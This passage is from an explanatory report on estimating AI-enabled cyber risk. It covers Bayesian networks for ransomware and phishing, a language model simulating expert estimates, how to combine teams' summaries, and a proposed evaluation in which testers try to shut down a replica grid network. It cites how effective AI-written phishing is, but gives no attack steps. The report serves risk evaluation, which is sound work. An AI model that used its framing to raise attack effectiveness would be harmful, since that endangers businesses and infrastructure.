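Nine human experts supplied estimates for only one network, which covers ransomware attacks on small businesses. Each expert gave 50 estimates in each of two rounds. For the other eight networks, Murray and colleagues prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. One human expert then looked through the answers for implausible values.

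They also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware network to compare them with the human experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human estimates implied much larger increases in total risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more closely, perhaps only because all five were the same model.

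Some of their answers were inconsistent. The calculated risk sometimes fell when the attackers' AI could solve a harder task, even though the prompt specified that it could still solve all the easier ones. The human experts made mistakes too, and one gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI. Their stated ranges also didn't consistently reflect how reliable their estimates were. An expert whose estimate is far from the group's average should usually give a wider range, but the correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

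### How much AI adds, and how uncertain the estimates are

With the best benchmark results of October 2025, the estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine networks. The estimate rose further for AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. The October 2025 estimates, labeled "current", are now more than a year old.

In the other two networks, which cover ransomware attacks on large companies and state espionage, AI appeared to lower the risk. The simulated experts argued that unreliable tools would hinder skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which cut off the highest values and lowered the averages. Some of the apparent fall therefore comes from how the language model expresses uncertainty.

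For ransomware attacks on small businesses, the simulated experts' figures give these ranges:

| | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attack succeeds, AI of October 2025 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Chance that an attack succeeds, AI that solves every task | 1.3% | 4.4% | 18% |
| Yearly damage, AI of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
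| Yearly damage, AI that solves every task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

For the AI of October 2025, the top of the damage range is about 200 times the bottom. The two damage ranges overlap almost completely, but this doesn't mean the estimators doubted the increase. An estimator who gave high figures for one level of AI may have given high figures for both.

The baseline of $102 million a year without AI isn't comparable to the $103 million for the AI of October 2025, so the $1 million difference doesn't measure what the AI adds. The $102 million comes from multiplying best guesses, while the $103 million is the most likely value of a very lopsided distribution. In the October 2025 case, multiplying the most likely values for the separate tactics gives an 11% chance of success, or 4% including the chance that the victim pays, but the most likely value for the whole attack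 is 1.6%.

Teams' summaries can be multiplied together if they are means of independent quantities, but not if they are most likely values. Murray and colleagues note that people asked for a central estimate tend to give the most likely value, so they fitted a distribution to each expert's answers and drew random samples from it. A coordinator who asks for a "best guess" and treats it as a mean could get a badly wrong score, even if the teams are careful and honest.

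Murray and colleagues did compare their baseline with outcomes once. The baseline implies that the ten criminal groups in the ransomware network collect about $20 million a year. If all of the estimated 3,000 people in this business earned money at the same rate per person, the total would be $600 million. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, reported $813 million for 2024. The agreement suggests that the baseline has roughly the right scale. But errors in separate factors could cancel, and the check is not fully independent because Chainalysis was also a source for the share of victims who pay.

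None of the nine networks contained a private model that its owner kept from the others. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet.

### Berkeley's phishing network

The January 2026 paper by Jackson and colleagues from the University of California, Berkeley, which lists the tests of Bayesian networks described above, also sketches a network for phishing. The network's final variable is whether an employee opens a malicious email, and its other variables include how well AI writes and how well technical filters work. The researchers chose the variables from public research, company reports and government statistics. They give no overall estimate of risk, and the work did not involve separate teams or private models.

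One experiment they cite shows why the arrows matter. In it, 54% of people clicked on links in messages from a fully automated AI system, about the same as for messages by human experts and far above the 12% for ordinary phishing. A language model detected 97.25% of phishing messages. Multiplying the click rate by the share that escaped detection gives about a 1.5% chance that a message gets past the filter and is clicked. But the messages that get past the filter may also be the ones most likely to fool a person, which would make the true figure higher. The network would need an arrow or a shared cause to allow for this.

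Other evidence is harder to turn into a probability. Recorded phishing attacks per quarter rose about fourfold between 2020 and 2025, but that doesn't show how much of the rise AI caused. Jackson and colleagues also warn that industry reports may exaggerate threats to increase demand for security products. The researchers conclude that there is no standard method yet for turning evaluation results into probabilities for a network.

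### Whether breaking a risk into parts helps

The cyber networks rely on experts answering many narrow questions. The alternative is to describe a new AI model to the experts and ask directly how much damage it is likely to cause in a year. People disagree about which method gives the better estimate.

The case for asking directly is that an expert can allow for effects the formula leaves out. A profitable attack attracts more attackers, and heavy losses make defenders spend more on security. The cyber networks treat the number of attackers and the damage per attack as separate factors, so they leave out both effects. In their workshop report, Jackson and colleagues describe most current risk models as snapshots that don't show attackers and defenders adapting to each other. Adding these reactions is possible but requires more parameters and more guesses.

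Errors can also build up. Suppose an attack has ten steps and every estimate is 10% too low. The product is then 65% too low, about as bad as a direct estimate that is too low by a factor of three. If the ten errors are unrelated, some cancel, and the product is typically off by about a third. So breaking a risk into steps improves the overall estimate if experts judge narrow steps much more accurately than the whole risk and don't all make the same mistake. Some participants in the workshop doubted that the available data justified more detail, and worried that the detail would make estimates look more accurate than they were.

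Narrow questions make it easier to find the source of a disagreement. Two experts who give very different totals may be imagining different attackers. If they answer the same precise question about each step, a reader can see which steps they disagree on. Murray and colleagues give this as a reason for publishing uncertain numbers. The breakdown also shows which step a defender should try to block.

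But it can also hide a disagreement. Suppose two experts accept every figure in the grid example, but only one expects operators to strengthen their defences after the first attempted attack. They will disagree about the total because they disagree about the formula, which the organisers chose. A published list of the agreed parts would not show this.

Murray and colleagues collected estimates of the parts but not direct estimates of the total, so their results can't show whether calculating the total is more accurate than estimating it directly. The same experts could also estimate the total themselves before they see the calculated one. A large gap between the two would be a reason to look for an arrow missing from the network. For events that happen often enough to count, such as successful attacks in a monthly exercise, organisers could also record which method came closer to the actual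 number.

The two methods can be useful even if their totals differ. Jackson and colleagues argue that it may matter more whether models rank the options in the same order. They favour keeping several models and studying where the results differ.

Teams with private evidence have to divide the problem, even if that makes the estimate somewhat worse, because nobody has seen enough to judge the whole risk directly. An outside forecaster's direct estimate would still be an easy check on the result.

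### A small experiment with three teams

None of these projects had separate AI developers or evaluators combine private models, and the workshop report on open problems, published in September 2026, doesn't describe such a trial either. So the projects can't show whether AI evaluators who share only summaries would reach the same score as someone with all their evidence.

A small experiment could test this with one AI model, three teams and a staged attack. The organisers could use a model whose weights anyone can download, so they could run it with and without added safeguards and wouldn't need a company's secrets. The harmful event would be a tester shutting down a replica of a grid operator's network while defenders try to stop it. A capability team and a safeguards team would do the same jobs as before. A defence team would replace the threat team and estimate how often attacks succeed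 with and without the model's help.

1. Everyone agrees on the variables, two sets of safeguards, the loss and the summaries to send.
2. Each team runs its own tests, keeps the results private and sends its summaries.
3. The coordinator calculates a score for each set of safeguards from the summaries alone.
4. Two groups of analysts, working separately, receive all the test results and the teams' notes. Each calculates its own scores without seeing anyone else's.
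5. The organisers publish all the scores before running any end-to-end trials.

The main result is the gap between the coordinator's score and the analysts' scores. If the experiment matched the earlier hidden-ability case, the coordinator would report 0.0124 and the analysts about 0.0136, a gap equal to half the risk the model appeared to add. A second group of analysts is needed because people with the same evidence also disagree. If one group calculated 0.0131 and the other 0.0141, the two groups would differ more from each other than the first group did from the coordinator, so the gap might be ordinary disagreement. If both calculated 0.0136, the summaries would almost certainly have left something out.

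The organisers should also measure what the gap costs. They can use the analysts' figures to calculate how much worse the coordinator's choice is than the best option. When the coordinator left out twenty failed trials in the earlier example, it chose the stricter safeguards, which cost $8.5 million according to the full calculation. By this measure, even a large gap costs nothing if it leaves the choice unchanged.

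The coordinator could find the cause of a gap by asking for more information in stages and recalculating each time. In the hidden-ability case, variances alone would not close the gap, but separate figures for a model with the ability and one without it would.

With two people in each team, two in each group of analysts and one coordinator, the exercise would have eleven participants. That is enough to measure a gap between the scores, but testing one AI model can't show which score is more accurate. In the hidden-ability case, the coordinator thinks four success rates are equally likely, while the analysts think only the lowest and highest are possible. Even if hundreds of trials established that the rate was the highest of the four, the analysts would have given it only twice the probability that the coordinator did. Judging accuracy would require repeating the exercise on many models.

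The experiment would also lack the pressure of a real release, since no team would gain from a low score. In a later round, the organisers could promise the safeguards team a bonus if the coordinator chose the cheaper safeguards, and measure how much the team's figures changed.
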